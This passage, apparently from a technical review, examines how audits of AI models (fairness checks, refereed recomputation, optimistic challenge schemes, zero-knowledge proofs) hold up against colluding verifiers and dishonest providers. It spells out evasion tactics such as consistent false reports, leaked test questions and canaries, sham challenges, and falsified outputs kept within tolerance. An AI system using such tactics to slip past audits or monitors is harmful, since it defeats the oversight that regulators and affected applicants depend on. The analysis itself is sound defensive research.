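Biswas and colleagues prove when one such report is enough. Let τ be the tolerance, and suppose each group already has at least 10 questions in the pool, for τ = 0.05. The attacker can then bring the estimate inside the tolerance if and only if two conditions hold:

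- For at least one y, φ(y) is above −τ, so the report is large enough to reach the tolerated range.
- Either φ(0) or φ(n) is below τ, so at least one report does not overshoot it.

The proof works because moving one question from one group to the other changes φ by at most 1/(min(A, B) + 1). That step is smaller than the width of the tolerated range, so the attacker cannot skip over the range. The second condition holds once the larger group has about nine times as many questions as one round's budget. In practice, success depends on how far the pooled estimate is from the tolerance and how large the pool is. In the earlier example, 300 invented questions move the estimate from −0.23 to −0.045 and the model passes. With ten times as many honest questions at the same rates, the same 300 move it only to −0.207.

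But the attacker can repeat the lie in every round, and old lies stay in the totals. On Civil Comments, without further defence, one attacker brought the estimate within the tolerance after about 80% of the rounds, two attackers after 25%, and three after 10%.

Auditopus therefore compares each auditor's new counts with its own earlier ones. An honest auditor draws from the same set of questions every time, so its figures should vary only by chance. Each recipient checks three of them: the share of questions about group A, the rate of positive decisions in group A, and the rate in group B. For each, it calculates

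z = (s − mp)/√(mp(1 − p)),

where m is the number of questions or decisions in the new report, s is the number that belong to group A or are positive, and p is the rate in the auditor's earlier reports. The z-score measures the surprise in standard deviations. The suspicion score S is the largest of the three, ignoring signs, with a cap of 8. The recipient multiplies the new counts by

w = (1 + S)^−2

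before adding them to the pool, and never revises that weight later. The first report has no history, so it counts in full.

In the tests, the attacker starts with a neutral report of 150 questions and 75 positive decisions for each group, because it has not yet seen anyone else's figures. If it then reports 150 positive decisions out of 150 for group A, z is about 12. The cap reduces S to 8 and the weight is 1/81, so the 300 invented questions count as fewer than four.

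Honest reports lose weight too, keeping about 22% of it on average if the three z-scores are independent and vary as chance predicts. This adds some error but does little harm as long as it affects all honest auditors about equally. The comparison also needs several rounds to work. When Biswas and colleagues raised the budget to 3,000 questions, some audits had six rounds or fewer, and the attack succeeded more often in one of the cases.

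### What the tests found

Biswas and colleagues tested the scheme on two language models, each with a different dataset. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct judged whether comments in Civil Comments were toxic, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct guessed people's occupations from short biographies in the Bias in Bios dataset. For each dataset they chose three comparisons, one each with a large, a medium and a small true gap, all outside the tolerance of 0.05. Each audit had 20 honest auditors and between 1 and 19 adversaries. They tested each number of adversaries with 20 random seeds, for a total of 380 attacked audits per comparison. Every adversary reported zero, and the final verdict was the median of all the auditors' estimates.

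The table gives the share of these audits in which the unfair model passed as fair.

| Comparison | True gap | No defence | Median | Trimmed mean | Auditopus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies: nurse, men and women | −0.272 | 95% | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Biographies: physician, women and men | −0.148 | 97% | 46% | 71% | 0% |
| Biographies: teacher, men and women | −0.063 | 100% | 20% | 53% | 9% |
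| All biographies | | 97% | 24% | 41% | 3% |
| Comments: Christian and Muslim | −0.228 | 95% | 42% | 63% | 0% |
| Comments: Christian and Jewish | −0.190 | 99% | 33% | 35% | 0% |
| Comments: Black and White | −0.060 | 97% | 68% | 80% | 78% |
| All comments | | 97% | 48% | 59% | 26% |

No model with a large or medium gap passed under Auditopus, even when 19 of the 39 auditors were adversaries. Its average error was 0.034 on both datasets, compared with about 0.16 without a defence. The median seems to do well on the nurse comparison only because the adversaries usually pushed its estimate further from zero, which exaggerated the unfairness. With 19 adversaries, the model passed 55% of those audits.

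Auditopus did much worse on small gaps. On the teacher comparison, it made no mistakes with up to three adversaries, but with 19 the model passed in 20% of audits. On the comparison between comments about Black and White people, the model passed in half the audits with no adversaries and in every audit with 19. The true gap there was only 0.01 outside the tolerance, and down-weighting honest reports introduced enough error to hide it. Biswas and colleagues conclude that a gap this close to the threshold is at the limit of what such an audit can detect. The lender's 15-point gap is well above the threshold, but a lender with a 6-point gap could probably pass even with no adversaries.

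### What a coordinated coalition could do

The attackers in these tests do not coordinate, so several push the estimate at once, overshoot, and then correct for each other's lies. This makes their reports erratic and easy to catch. Each attacker also targets the plain sum of the counts and ignores the weights the defence applies.

Biswas and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who stay consistent across rounds can evade checks of this kind, but reply that such attackers could no longer adjust their reports to cancel the honest ones. This is less reassuring if the provider is part of the coalition. The lender can measure its own gap on its own applicants before the audit starts and tell each colluder what to report in every round, so the colluders would not need to adjust their reports.

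Their formula suggests that steady lies could be very effective, though nobody has tested this. An auditor that reports the same figures in every round gets a suspicion score near zero and a weight near 1. Honest auditors' weights average about 0.22, so the liar has as much influence as roughly four and a half honest auditors. Suppose one colluder sits with six honest verifiers on the lender's committee. Without the defence, the colluder has to claim that the lender favours group B by 55 points to bring the pooled gap below 5 points, but with the defence it only has to claim about 8 points in every round.

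A rule against reports that vary too little would stop this trick. But the colluder could invent a population and draw its figures at random from that, so that they varied as honest figures do. It would lose its extra weight, but other auditors could not tell it apart from an honest auditor with unusual applicants. If two such colluders on the committee share the lie between them, each needs to claim a gap of only 20 points in favour of group B. Honest auditors in the tests often had more extreme local estimates.

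If a regulator takes the median of the final estimates, as in the tests, a coalition with a majority can decide the result without manipulating the weighting. For example, four colluders on a committee of seven can make the median zero by all reporting zero. Admitting only known auditors does not prevent this, because the 30 colluders may be real organisations that have agreed to help the lender.

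### When the provider knows the questions

Colluders can also change the model's answers, rather than the counts, by leaking audit questions to the provider. Biswas and colleagues assume that the provider treats these questions like any other traffic because it cannot tell them apart. A colluder can reveal only its own questions if each verifier keeps a separate set, but a single leak exposes the whole test if the committee shares one list. The honest verifiers will then accurately report answers that the provider prepared in advance.

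A provider may not need an informant to learn the test questions. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Reuters report about Meta's Ad Library, which lets outsiders search for advertisements. According to the report, Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements. It then ran the same searches and deleted what it found, which made the problem look smaller without the cost of checking all its advertisers.

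A provider that knows the questions has to change very few answers. If d is the true gap, ε the tolerance, and n_min the number of questions about the smaller group, Godinot and colleagues show that it needs at least

(|d| − ε) × n_min

changes, rounded up. The reason is that one changed answer shifts the gap by at most 1/n_min. With 400 questions split evenly between two groups, the lender could bring its gap from 15 points down to 5 by changing 20 answers. Hiding a single excess point would take only two.

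One way to catch this is to plant canaries, questions whose true answers the auditor already knows, for example because it asked them earlier through the provider's public service. If the provider changes m of n answers, and each of k canaries has a probability q of going unrecognised, the chance of catching at least one change is

1 − (1 − qm/n)^k.

With q at 0.8, five canaries would catch the lender's 20 changes 18% of the time, and 50 canaries would catch them 87% of the time.

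### Hiding the questions from the provider

In August 2026, Godinot and colleagues proposed an oblivious audit, in which the provider answers questions without learning which ones the auditor chose. Their protocol, R²esPIR, has three main steps:

1. The auditor and the provider agree on a large set of candidate questions.
2. The provider runs its model on all of them and commits to the answers.
3. The auditor picks a random sample, retrieves only those answers, and calculates the gap.

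The third step uses private information retrieval, a cryptographic method for looking up a database entry without revealing which one. The auditor encrypts a list that has a one at the position it wants and zeros everywhere else. The provider multiplies its table of answers by this encrypted list and returns the result, which only the auditor can decrypt. The version used here also lets the auditor check that the provider is using the table it committed to. A lookup in a 128 KiB table takes about a millisecond, so the method adds little time.

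A provider that wants to pass must now change answers throughout the candidate set. Godinot and colleagues calculate a number of changes that lets it pass with probability at least 1 − δ:

(|d| − ε + √(2 ln(4/δ)/n_min)) × N_min.

Here d is the gap on the whole candidate set, N_min is the size of its smaller group, and n_min is the size of the smaller group in the auditor's sample. The square root is a safety margin, because an unlucky sample may show a larger gap than the full set. The formula gives an upper estimate of the number of changes a provider needs to make, so fewer may be enough.

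They applied the formulas to three datasets, including records of credit-card customers. The provider's aim was to hide half of its gap, and q was 0.8. With 50 canaries, the calculated chance of catching it roughly doubled in most cases:

| Data and groups | Questions known | Questions hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Credit cards, gender | 20.2% | 36.4% |
| COMPAS (criminal reoffending), race | 67.9% | 90.0% |
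| HateDay (social media posts), language | 1.5% | 2.8% |

The doubling depends heavily on how Godinot and colleagues set up the comparison. In all seven settings they examined, the safety margin was larger than the tolerance, so even removing the whole gap did not satisfy the formula. They used that strategy anyway because it came closest. A provider that knows the questions removes only half the gap, so not knowing them about doubles the share of changed answers, and with it the chance of hitting a canary. A provider willing to accept a less certain pass could change fewer answers and have a better chance of escaping detection.

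### When the auditor is the leak

Godinot and colleagues treat the provider as the only adversary, so their results do not cover a dishonest auditor, though the design suggests what would happen if the auditor were dishonest.

A colluding auditor can help a provider cheat by choosing the sample and leaking it before the provider commits to its answers. The auditor could pick 400 questions, send the list to the lender, and later claim to have drawn them at random. The lender would then need to change only 20 answers in the entire candidate set. Encryption does not prevent this, since the auditor already knows which questions it will retrieve. A leak after the commitment is useless, because the provider can no longer change its answers.

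A random draw that neither side controls would close this gap, as long as it happened after the commitment. For instance, the seven verifiers could each contribute a random number and combine them to select the questions. They would have to commit to their numbers first, so that the last to reveal its number could not steer the draw. Alternatively, each verifier could take its own sample from the same committed answers. A colluder could then help the lender prepare for the colluder's sample, but an honest verifier's sample would remain unpredictable.

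Canaries are harder to protect, because the auditor has to know them before the provider answers. If one auditor holds them all and leaks them, q falls to zero and the lender can avoid every one. Splitting the canaries among several verifiers limits the damage. Suppose the candidate set has 2,000 applications, half from each group, and the lender removes its entire 15-point gap by changing 150 answers. If seven verifiers hold ten canaries each, the chance of catching a change is about 99%. If four of them leak theirs, the chance with the remaining 30 is still 84%.

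The candidate set is another weakness, because both sides know it in advance. A provider can behave fairly on that set and unfairly everywhere else, as Godinot and colleagues acknowledge. If the colluding auditor also helps to choose the set, it can leave out the kinds of application the lender treats worst. The other verifiers would have to check that the set resembles the lender's real applicants.

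None of this stops the auditor from lying about the answers it retrieved. Only the auditor can decrypt them, so it could find a gap of 15 points and report a gap of 3. To catch this, other verifiers would have to repeat the audit or see proof of the answers it received.

### Secret questions split between several checkers

An earlier scheme, *OML* (Cheng, Contente and colleagues, 2024), also divided secret questions among several checkers, but its purpose was to let companies download a model while still charging them for each use. Before releasing the model, its owner trains it to give particular responses to secret prompts, called fingerprints. A company that hosts the model must get a signed permission for every query. Checkers, which the paper calls provers, pose as ordinary customers and send the secret prompts. If the host's service gives the planted response and the platform has no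 record of a permission, the host has broken its licence.

A dishonest prover could warn the host about its prompts, so that the host refuses to answer them. Cheng and colleagues therefore give each prover a separate set of prompts and assume that at least one prover is honest. If a host skips the permission for 5% of its queries, an honest prover with 100 working fingerprints catches it with probability 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4%, even if every other prover leaks. A dishonest prover could also accuse an honest host by inventing a response. Cheng and colleagues guard against this by withholding the planted responses from the provers. A prover who never queried the host would have to guess the right response, and the platform would reject a wrong guess.

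This depends on enough fingerprints surviving. Each prompt works only once, since the host may recognise it after a check. When Cheng and colleagues planted 1,024 fingerprints in a 7-billion-parameter model and then trained it further on ordinary instructions, 712 remained. The platform also has to be trustworthy, because it knows all the prompts and responses.

Separate question sets are easy to use in fairness audits, and Auditopus already uses them. Withholding the answers is harder, because nobody has a reference answer for a private loan application that only one verifier has seen. In OML, the platform can recognise an invented response because the model's owner planted the real one.

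## Recomputation and disputes: when one honest verifier is enough

Verifiers can repeat a computation, although they cannot repeat each other's private fairness tests. If the lender claims that version 4 of its model refused an application in March, anyone with that version and the application can rerun the model on the application. If two verifiers do this and report different results, at least one of them is wrong.

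When verifiers disagree, a trusted third party could find out which is right by rerunning the whole computation, but a regulator that could do this would have little need for verifiers. *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2011) shows how to settle the dispute with far less work. In its method, refereed delegation, a client gives the same computation to several servers and gets the right answer as long as at least one is honest. The referee, who may be the client, recomputes only one step.

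### Halving the dispute

A program runs as a sequence of steps, each of which turns one machine state (the contents of memory and registers) into the next. If two parties start from the same state and finish in different ones, they must diverge at some step. The referee finds that step by comparing hashes of their intermediate states.

Suppose the disputed computation has 2^20 steps, or 1,048,576. An honest verifier ran it correctly, while a colluder falsified step 700,000 and carried on from there. The referee asks both for the hash of the state at the midpoint, after step 524,288. The hashes match, so the divergence is in the second half, and the referee next tries the middle of that half:

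| Round | State compared | Hashes match? | Steps still in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | after step 524,288 | yes | 524,288 |
| 2 | after step 786,432 | no | 262,144 |
| 3 | after step 655,360 | yes | 131,072 |
| 4 | after step 720,896 | no | 65,536 |
| … | … | … | … |
| 20 | after step 699,999 | yes | 1 |

After 20 halvings, the parties agree on the state after step 699,999 and disagree on the state after step 700,000. The referee then runs step 700,000 itself. If each hash is the Merkle root of a state, the referee needs only the few values that this step uses, with proofs that they belong to the agreed state. A computation a thousand times longer would take ten more halvings.

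The honest verifier wins because the disputed stretch always begins with a state that both parties accept. The honest verifier accepts only true states, so the referee recomputes the one step left in dispute from a true state and gets the same result as the honest verifier. The colluder can lie about any midpoint, but this only changes the step at which the referee catches it. If the colluder stops answering, it loses by default.

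Adding colluders does not help an attacker, because the result is not decided by vote. If six colluders on the lender's committee claim the same false result, the honest verifier defeats them all in one dispute. If they make six different claims, the honest verifier needs at most six disputes, or 120 rounds in total. The guarantee fails only if all seven verifiers collude, which is far less likely than a colluding majority.

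### Disputes about neural networks

Halving suits a processor that carries out one instruction at a time. Neural networks run on chips that do thousands of operations in parallel, and their states can take up many gigabytes. Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025), in *Verde*, measured about 15 seconds to hash one training state of a model with 8 billion parameters, so hashing after every training step would be slow. Their protocol therefore searches in two phases:

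1. Both parties hash their states only at intervals. The referee finds the first hashes that differ, and the parties rerun that stretch with more frequent checkpoints. They repeat this until one training step is left.
2. Both parties hash every operator in that step, such as a matrix multiplication, together with its inputs and outputs. The referee finds the first operator on which they differ.

If the parties disagree about which operator comes next or what its inputs are, their earlier commitments show who is right. The referee has to recompute the operator only if the parties agree on its inputs but claim different outputs. Arun and colleagues estimate that this takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model. A single loan decision has no training steps to search through, so the search can start with the operators.

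With N checkpoints at each level, each party must rerun a fraction 1/N + 1/N² + … of the training, which sums to 1/(N − 1). That is about 5% with 20 checkpoints and 1% with 100. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the extra checkpoints increase storage from a few hundred gigabytes to a few terabytes.

The protocol assumes that honest parties get exactly the same numbers, which they often do not. Computers round after each operation, so the order matters. In 32-bit arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, but (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. Different chips add numbers in different orders. Arun and colleagues wrote a library called RepOps that fixes the order on every chip, at the cost of leaving some of the chip's parallel capacity unused. They measured how much longer models took to run with it:

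| Model | Chip | Extra time to run | Extra time to train |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT (66 million parameters) | T4 | 74% | 258% |
| DistilBERT | A100, 40 GB | 84% | 312% |
| Llama, 1 billion | T4 | 218% | 374% |
| Llama, 1 billion | A100, 40 GB | 58% | 67% |
| Llama, 8 billion | A100, 80 GB | 98% | 126% (fine-tuning) |

At least two parties also have to do the computation, so running the smaller Llama model twice on an A100 takes about 3.2 times as much computing time as one ordinary run. The February 2025 version of RepOps handles only 32-bit arithmetic on a single chip, whereas developers often use lower precision and spread large models over many chips.

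### Accepting results unless someone objects

Optimistic verification avoids most of the duplicate work. One party runs the model and posts the result, which becomes final unless somebody challenges it within a set period called the challenge window. The search for the disputed step begins only after a challenge. *Game of Coding* (2026) points out that one honest challenger is enough even when most participants are dishonest.

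*TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025; latest version at EuroSys, April 2026) applies this to neural networks without requiring identical numbers. A challenger reruns the model and objects if the output differs from the provider's by more than a published tolerance. The two then repeatedly divide the model's operators into parts and select the first part whose output is outside the tolerance, until one operator remains.

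Disputes over four models took 11 to 13 rounds when each round halved the set of operators in question. Splitting the operators into 12 parts per round reduced this to about three rounds on BERT-large, a language model. During the search, the challenger did between 0.39 and 1.24 times the computation of an ordinary run. When nobody objected, the settings that TAO requires slowed Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, by 0.3%. Posting a result used about 226,000 gas, the unit in which the Ethereum blockchain charges for computation, and a full dispute used about 2 million.

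### How a coalition can stop the honest challenger

These schemes protect the lender's applicants only if an honest challenger is online, has the inputs and can publish its challenge in time, and an honest referee judges the dispute. A coalition can attack any of these conditions.

A dishonest provider could bribe everyone who is able to check its work. In TAO, a challenger needs about as much computing power as the provider, so there may be few people to bribe. *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification of Nondeterministic Compound AI* (Alimoğlu, 2026) excludes collusion among all challengers because it defeats any optimistic scheme. Arun and colleagues add that verifiers who use the same data centre may fail together without colluding.

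Letting every verifier on the register challenge a result makes bribery harder. Suppose each honest verifier has a 5% chance of checking a given result, independently of the others. If only the committee may object and it has five honest members, a false result goes unchecked 77% of the time. If all 70 honest verifiers may object, that figure falls below 3%. Even so, verifiers may have little financial reason to check.

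Yao and colleagues also have the coordinator, which runs the disputes, audit results at random. If it audits a share φ of results, volunteers challenge a share φ_ch, and the tolerance hides a share ε of false results, the chance of catching a false one is

(φ + φ_ch)(1 − ε).

A coalition that bribes every volunteer reduces φ_ch to zero but does not stop the audits. With φ at 5% and ε close to zero, a lender that falsifies 50 independent decisions has less than an 8% chance of escaping detection. But a committee decides these audits, and the coalition may gain control of it.

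A colluder could also challenge the lender's false result and deliberately lose. If a result became final after surviving one dispute, this sham challenge would shut out the honest challenger. Verde prevents this by requiring each competing result to be disputed against the others, so a false result that survives a sham challenge must still survive the honest one.

A challenger cannot rerun a computation without its inputs. TAO is designed for models whose weights and structure are public, though a company with a private model could give access to selected parties. The lender would have to show its model and its applicants' data to some of the verifiers, and the fewer it admits, the fewer the coalition has to bribe. To address this, Alimoğlu makes the party that recorded the result responsible for supplying the evidence. If that party does not provide the input, output, context and rules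 for comparison within an agreed period, the verdict is "unavailable", which has the same consequence as a mismatch. The rule flagged all 15 cases in which Alimoğlu withheld an item, but it cannot show whether the lender refused, the network failed or the challenger was at fault.

Even with the inputs, the challenger can run out of time. In *AGNT2* (2026), a blockchain design for transactions between AI agents, the main challenge window is one hour. Fetching the data takes one to five minutes, recomputing the batch and preparing the proof take less than a minute each, and publishing the proof takes less than five. The total of about 8 to 12 minutes leaves a wide margin for accidental outages. Deliberate obstruction could still use up the hour, for example if colluders control what enters the blockchain and leave the challenge out, or if the lender hands over the data after 55 minutes. Many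 schemes therefore use windows of several days, but the verdict stays provisional until the window closes.

Disputes have internal deadlines too. In TAO, a party that does not respond in time loses the round, so a coalition could win by knocking the honest challenger offline when a response is due. Using fewer rounds gives the coalition fewer chances to do this. Splitting the disputed stretch of computation into 32 parts each round, instead of two, would find one step among 2^20 in four rounds instead of 20, because 32^4 = 2^20.

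The coalition may also control the referee. If the client is the referee, nobody else has to believe its ruling, and a lender that refereed its own audit could rule in its own favour. A smart contract is harder to corrupt. *Refereed Delegation of Computation Using Smart Contracts* gives protocols with security proofs for using a contract as the referee, with two or more servers. However, Ethereum's contracts have no built-in support for the decimal arithmetic that neural networks use. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes how OPML, another optimistic scheme, continues the search down to low-level instructions that a contract can check.

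In other schemes a committee decides the dispute, so one honest verifier is not enough. *EigenAI* (2026) runs the model so that honest results are identical byte for byte. When somebody files a full challenge, a stake-weighted committee reruns the request inside hardware that certifies which program ran, and votes on whether the bytes match. In TAO, the committee votes on the one operator still in dispute. If its seven members came from the lender's register, the coalition would again win 11.8% of the time. TAO needs this vote only for subtle falsifications. If the provider's output deviates by more than the theoretical limit on rounding error, a proof can settle the dispute without a vote, and a provider that substitutes a smaller model usually exceeds that limit by a wide margin.

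### False results inside the tolerance

A tolerance protects honest verifiers from false accusations, but it also lets a careful liar go undetected by keeping false results within it. Yao and colleagues set their tolerances by running each model on 50 inputs and four kinds of chip. They recorded how far each operator's results differed between chips and multiplied the largest differences by three.

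Yao and colleagues then attacked their own scheme. They used an optimisation program to search for small changes to the numbers inside a model that would change its answer while keeping every operator within tolerance. None of the 1,250 attempts on each of three models succeeded, even with the tolerance loosened threefold. The scheme raised no false alarms in 1,000 honest runs. They tested only attacks by a dishonest provider and assumed that everyone else followed the rules.

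Theoretical limits on rounding error were less effective. A limit guaranteed to cover the worst possible combination of rounding errors was so loose that up to 58.6% of attacks on BERT-large succeeded. Yao and colleagues therefore use a tighter limit that holds with at least 99.93% confidence. No attacks on BERT-large or the image model ResNet-152 succeeded under this limit, but up to 2.4% did on Qwen3-8B. For the language models, the measured differences between chips were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the theoretical limits.

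The choice of tolerance therefore affects how much the scheme depends on honest verifiers. The measured tolerance stopped every attack but needs an honest majority on the committee. Using the theoretical limit removes the need for a vote, though it lets some false results through.

Whoever sets the tolerance can widen it. In TAO, the model's owner publishes the tolerance, and in the lender's case the owner is the party being audited. Others can repeat the measurements behind the tolerance, and a regulator should have someone independent do so before the audit begins.

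### When honest reruns give different answers

A language model that picks its words at random causes much larger differences between runs than rounding does. Two honest runs may give the same answer in different words, or different answers. If the lender used such a model to explain its refusals, a verifier would have to decide whether two explanations were close enough to count as a match.

Alimoğlu studied this problem in September 2026 with a three-stage workflow: a language model answers a question, a search tool retrieves relevant paragraphs, and an outside service supplies a random number. The party that ran each stage commits to its input, output, context and rules for comparing results. A challenger can then rerun the stage several times, and accepts the claimed output if its median distance from the reruns is within a threshold.

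For the language model's answers, a separate model turns each text into a list of numbers, and the distance between two texts is one minus the similarity of their lists. Alimoğlu chose a threshold of 0.608 using 15 questions and tested it on another 15. It accepted 44 of 45 pairs of honest answers to the same question and rejected 104 of 105 pairs of answers to different questions.

Alimoğlu then tested four kinds of dishonest claim. The table shows how many the challenger caught with five reruns, with 95% intervals in brackets. The last column uses a different threshold, which the challenger calculates from its own reruns. (The intervals for 13 of 14 and 8 of 15 are calculated here with the formula that fits the others.)

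| Dishonest claim | Fixed threshold | Threshold from reruns |
|---|---|---|
| Answer to an unrelated question | 14 of 14 (78–100%) | 13 of 14 (69–99%) |
| False answer to the right question | 2 of 29 (2–22%) | 19 of 29 (47–80%) |
| False answer aimed at the fixed threshold | 2 of 15 (4–38%) | 8 of 15 (30–75%) |
| False answer aimed at the threshold from reruns | 0 of 15 (0–20%) | 11 of 15 (48–89%) |

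All 15 honest claims passed under both thresholds (80–100%).

More reruns did not help the fixed threshold. It caught 3 of the 29 false answers to the right question with one rerun and 2 with five. Extra reruns give a more precise estimate of the distance between a claim and an honest answer, but they do not change that distance. The false answers were typically about 0.24 from the reruns, well below the threshold of 0.608, so a better estimate only made the challenger more certain to accept them. One claim that reversed the order and dates of two Civil War battles was only 0.115 from a correct answer, because the measure compares what texts are about and both texts were about the same battles.

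A fixed threshold has to be loose enough for the question on which honest answers vary most. On a typical question, honest answers were only 0.088 apart. The alternative rule adjusts to each question by accepting a claim only if

median distance to the reruns ≤ μ + σ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the distances between the reruns themselves. Suppose five reruns produce ten such distances, with a mean of 0.09 and a standard deviation of 0.03. The threshold is then 0.12, which excludes a false answer at 0.24. An attacker cannot know this threshold in advance, because the challenger draws the reruns after the attacker has committed to its claim.

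A stricter threshold alone does not explain the improvement. The best fixed threshold Alimoğlu found that still accepted all 15 honest claims caught only 9 of the 29 false answers. The number of reruns affects honest parties under the new rule, which rejected 3 of the 15 honest claims when the challenger made only three reruns. With so few honest trials, the true rate of false accusations remains uncertain. An attacker could also avoid questions on which it expected to fail. When Alimoğlu excluded five claims the attacker could have avoided this way, the rule caught 6 of the remaining 10.

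A coalition has a further advantage here, because honest challengers whose reruns differ can reach different verdicts, and Alimoğlu's protocol has no way to decide between them. Suppose an honest verifier rejects the lender's explanation and six colluders report reruns that support it. The honest verifier cannot force a ruling by halving the dispute, because there is no single correct output to compare with. Recording the random choices would help where a rerun can reuse them. But a rerun that reuses the recorded value of the outside random number can only confirm that the lender used that value, not that the service supplied it.

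## What zero-knowledge proofs prevent and what they leave open

To rerun the lender's model, a verifier needs the model and the applicants' data, and the lender has good reasons to keep both secret. With a zero-knowledge proof, the lender runs the model itself and publishes a proof that it did so correctly. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the model or the applicants' data. Everyone who checks it gets the same answer, so there is no vote for colluding verifiers to control and no need to wait for a challenger.

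### Statements and witnesses

Every proof has a public statement and a secret witness, which is the information that makes the statement true. The party that makes the proof is the prover. Scaramuzza, Cordeiro Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, write the relation as

C(x, w) = y,

where C is a computation, x its public input, w the witness and y the public output. In the lender's case, x holds the commitments to the model and the test applications, w holds the model and the applications themselves, and y is the gap in approval rates.

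A proof system needs three properties, which Gopalakrishna (2026), in *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents*, defines in the standard way:

- Completeness: if the statement is true, an honest prover convinces the verifier, except with negligible probability.
- Soundness: if the statement is false, no prover can convince the verifier, except with negligible probability.
- Zero knowledge: the verifier learns only that the statement is true. Formally, someone without the witness could simulate everything the verifier sees.

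Most proofs about AI models are ZK-SNARKs, short proofs that the prover can publish once for everyone to check. Their soundness assumes that the prover has limited computing power. It also requires the prover to know a witness, because showing only that one exists would prove very little here. A hash is much shorter than the data behind it, so some set of applications with a 3-point gap almost certainly has the same hash as the lender's real applications. The prover cannot use that set because nobody can find it.

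### How the check catches a false calculation

Neural networks spend most of their time multiplying matrices, and there is a way to check a multiplication without repeating it. Wang (2025), in *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models*, builds on this method. Take a very small case, in which a model multiplies the row (2, 3) by a matrix with rows (1, 4) and (5, 2). The right answer is (17, 14). The verifier picks a random number z and compares two sums:

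y₁ + z·y₂ = x₁(w₁₁ + z·w₁₂) + x₂(w₂₁ + z·w₂₂).

If z is 10, the right side is 2 × 41 + 3 × 25 = 157, and the true answer, (17, 14), also gives 17 + 140 = 157. A prover who claims (17, 15) gets 167 and fails. The false answer (27, 13) also gives 157, but only when z is 10, so the prover must fix its answer before it learns z. In general, a false answer with N entries passes for at most N − 1 values of z, and proof systems typically choose z from around 10^76 values.

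In a published proof, no verifier is present to pick z, so the prover calculates it by hashing everything it has committed to (the Fiat–Shamir transform). If the prover changes its answer, the hash changes and so does z.

Proof systems use lookup tables for functions that are hard to build from additions and multiplications, such as exponentials. Their arithmetic uses whole numbers, so the prover first has to scale and round the model's decimals.

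### Proving an audit result

Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, presented an early design for complete audits, called ZkAudit. It proves the training of a model and the audit of that model separately. The training part has four steps:

1. The developer commits to every training example and publishes the commitments in sorted order.
2. A public source of random numbers fixes the order in which training uses the examples.
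3. For each batch of examples, the developer proves that the new weights follow from the old weights and that batch.
4. The developer publishes these proofs and a commitment to the final weights.

For the audit, a user then sends the developer any function of the data and the weights. The developer computes it and publishes the answer with another proof. This proof also hashes the weights, so anyone can confirm they match the ones from training.

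The random order prevents the developer from arranging the examples so that the model behaves differently on particular inputs. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues also describe a version without a public source of randomness, in which the Merkle root of the data determines the order. A developer could then, in principle, keep changing the random numbers in its commitments until it got an order it liked.

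The lender can skip the training proofs if its claim is only about what version 4 decides. It commits to version 4 and to 2,000 test applications, 1,000 each from groups A and B. The agreed function runs the model on every application, calculates each group's approval rate and subtracts one from the other. If the model approves 600 applicants from group A and 450 from group B, the lender can prove a gap of 15 percentage points. To check the proof, a reader needs only the two commitments, the function and the stated result. The lender would need the training proofs if it claimed, for example, that it had never trained the model on applicants' postcodes.

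### What proofs cost

ZkAudit was practical for small models. An audit of 1,020 images for copied material cost $108, or about 10 cents an image. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues estimated that a demographic audit would cost the same, because the proof requires the same amount of computation. At that rate, auditing 2,000 applications would cost the lender about $210. The most expensive audit they tried cost $8,456 and involved training a film recommender twice to see how a change in the inputs altered its recommendations. Rounding lowered the accuracy of the image models by 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points.

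Later systems handle language models. *VRMaaS* (Liao, Xi and colleagues, 2026) proved the outputs of reward models, which score the answers of other language models. The proposal *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) also reviews three older systems, ZKML, zkLLM and VeriLoRA. The table combines the figures for these systems. The hardware varied, so the times are only roughly comparable.

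| What one proof covers | Model | Time to make the proof |
|---|---|---|
| A number is below a limit (Gopalakrishna) | none | 0.006 s |
| One training step on one rating (Waiwitlikhit and colleagues) | small film recommender | 3–24 s |
| One training step on one image (Waiwitlikhit and colleagues) | MobileNet v2, an image classifier | 48–328 s |
| One output (ZKML) | GPT-2, 81 million parameters | about 1 hour |
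| One output (zkLLM) | 13 billion parameters | under 15 minutes |
| One fine-tuning step (VeriLoRA) | 13 billion parameters | about 250 s |
| One score (Liao and colleagues) | 1 to 8 billion parameters | 50–206 s |

Checking a proof is much faster than producing one. ZkAudit's proofs take 6 to 10 milliseconds to check, and those of Liao and colleagues take 1.9 to 5.1 seconds. If the lender used a model with 8 billion parameters, proving 2,000 decisions at 206 seconds each would take one machine almost five days, while a verifier could check all the proofs in under three hours.

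Much of the time goes into showing which model ran. In Liao and colleagues' work, linking the computation to the registered weights took 155 of the 206 seconds for the 8-billion-parameter model. Without that link, the lender could prove that some model had produced the score, but not that it was version 4.

Methods that need less computation than full zero-knowledge proofs give weaker guarantees. Scaramuzza and colleagues describe IMMACULATE, which makes full proofs for only a random sample of requests. They conclude that full zero-knowledge proofs suit on-demand audits, where an auditor asks about particular results and can wait for the answer.

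### What a coalition can and cannot do

Suppose the lender's true gap is 15 points and all seven committee members collude. They can sign seven reports that put the gap at 3 points, but neither they nor the lender can make a valid proof of that figure for the committed model and applications. If they publish a false proof, a journalist who checks it will see it fail. If the lender has instead proved a gap of 3 points, and six verifiers working for a competitor call the proof invalid, the seventh can invite anyone to check it.

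The size of the committee does not affect the soundness of a public proof. Random selection and appeals reduce the chance that a coalition controls the verdict, and a dispute over a single step needs an honest challenger who is online in time. A public proof needs none of these if its cryptographic assumptions hold and its program has no faults.

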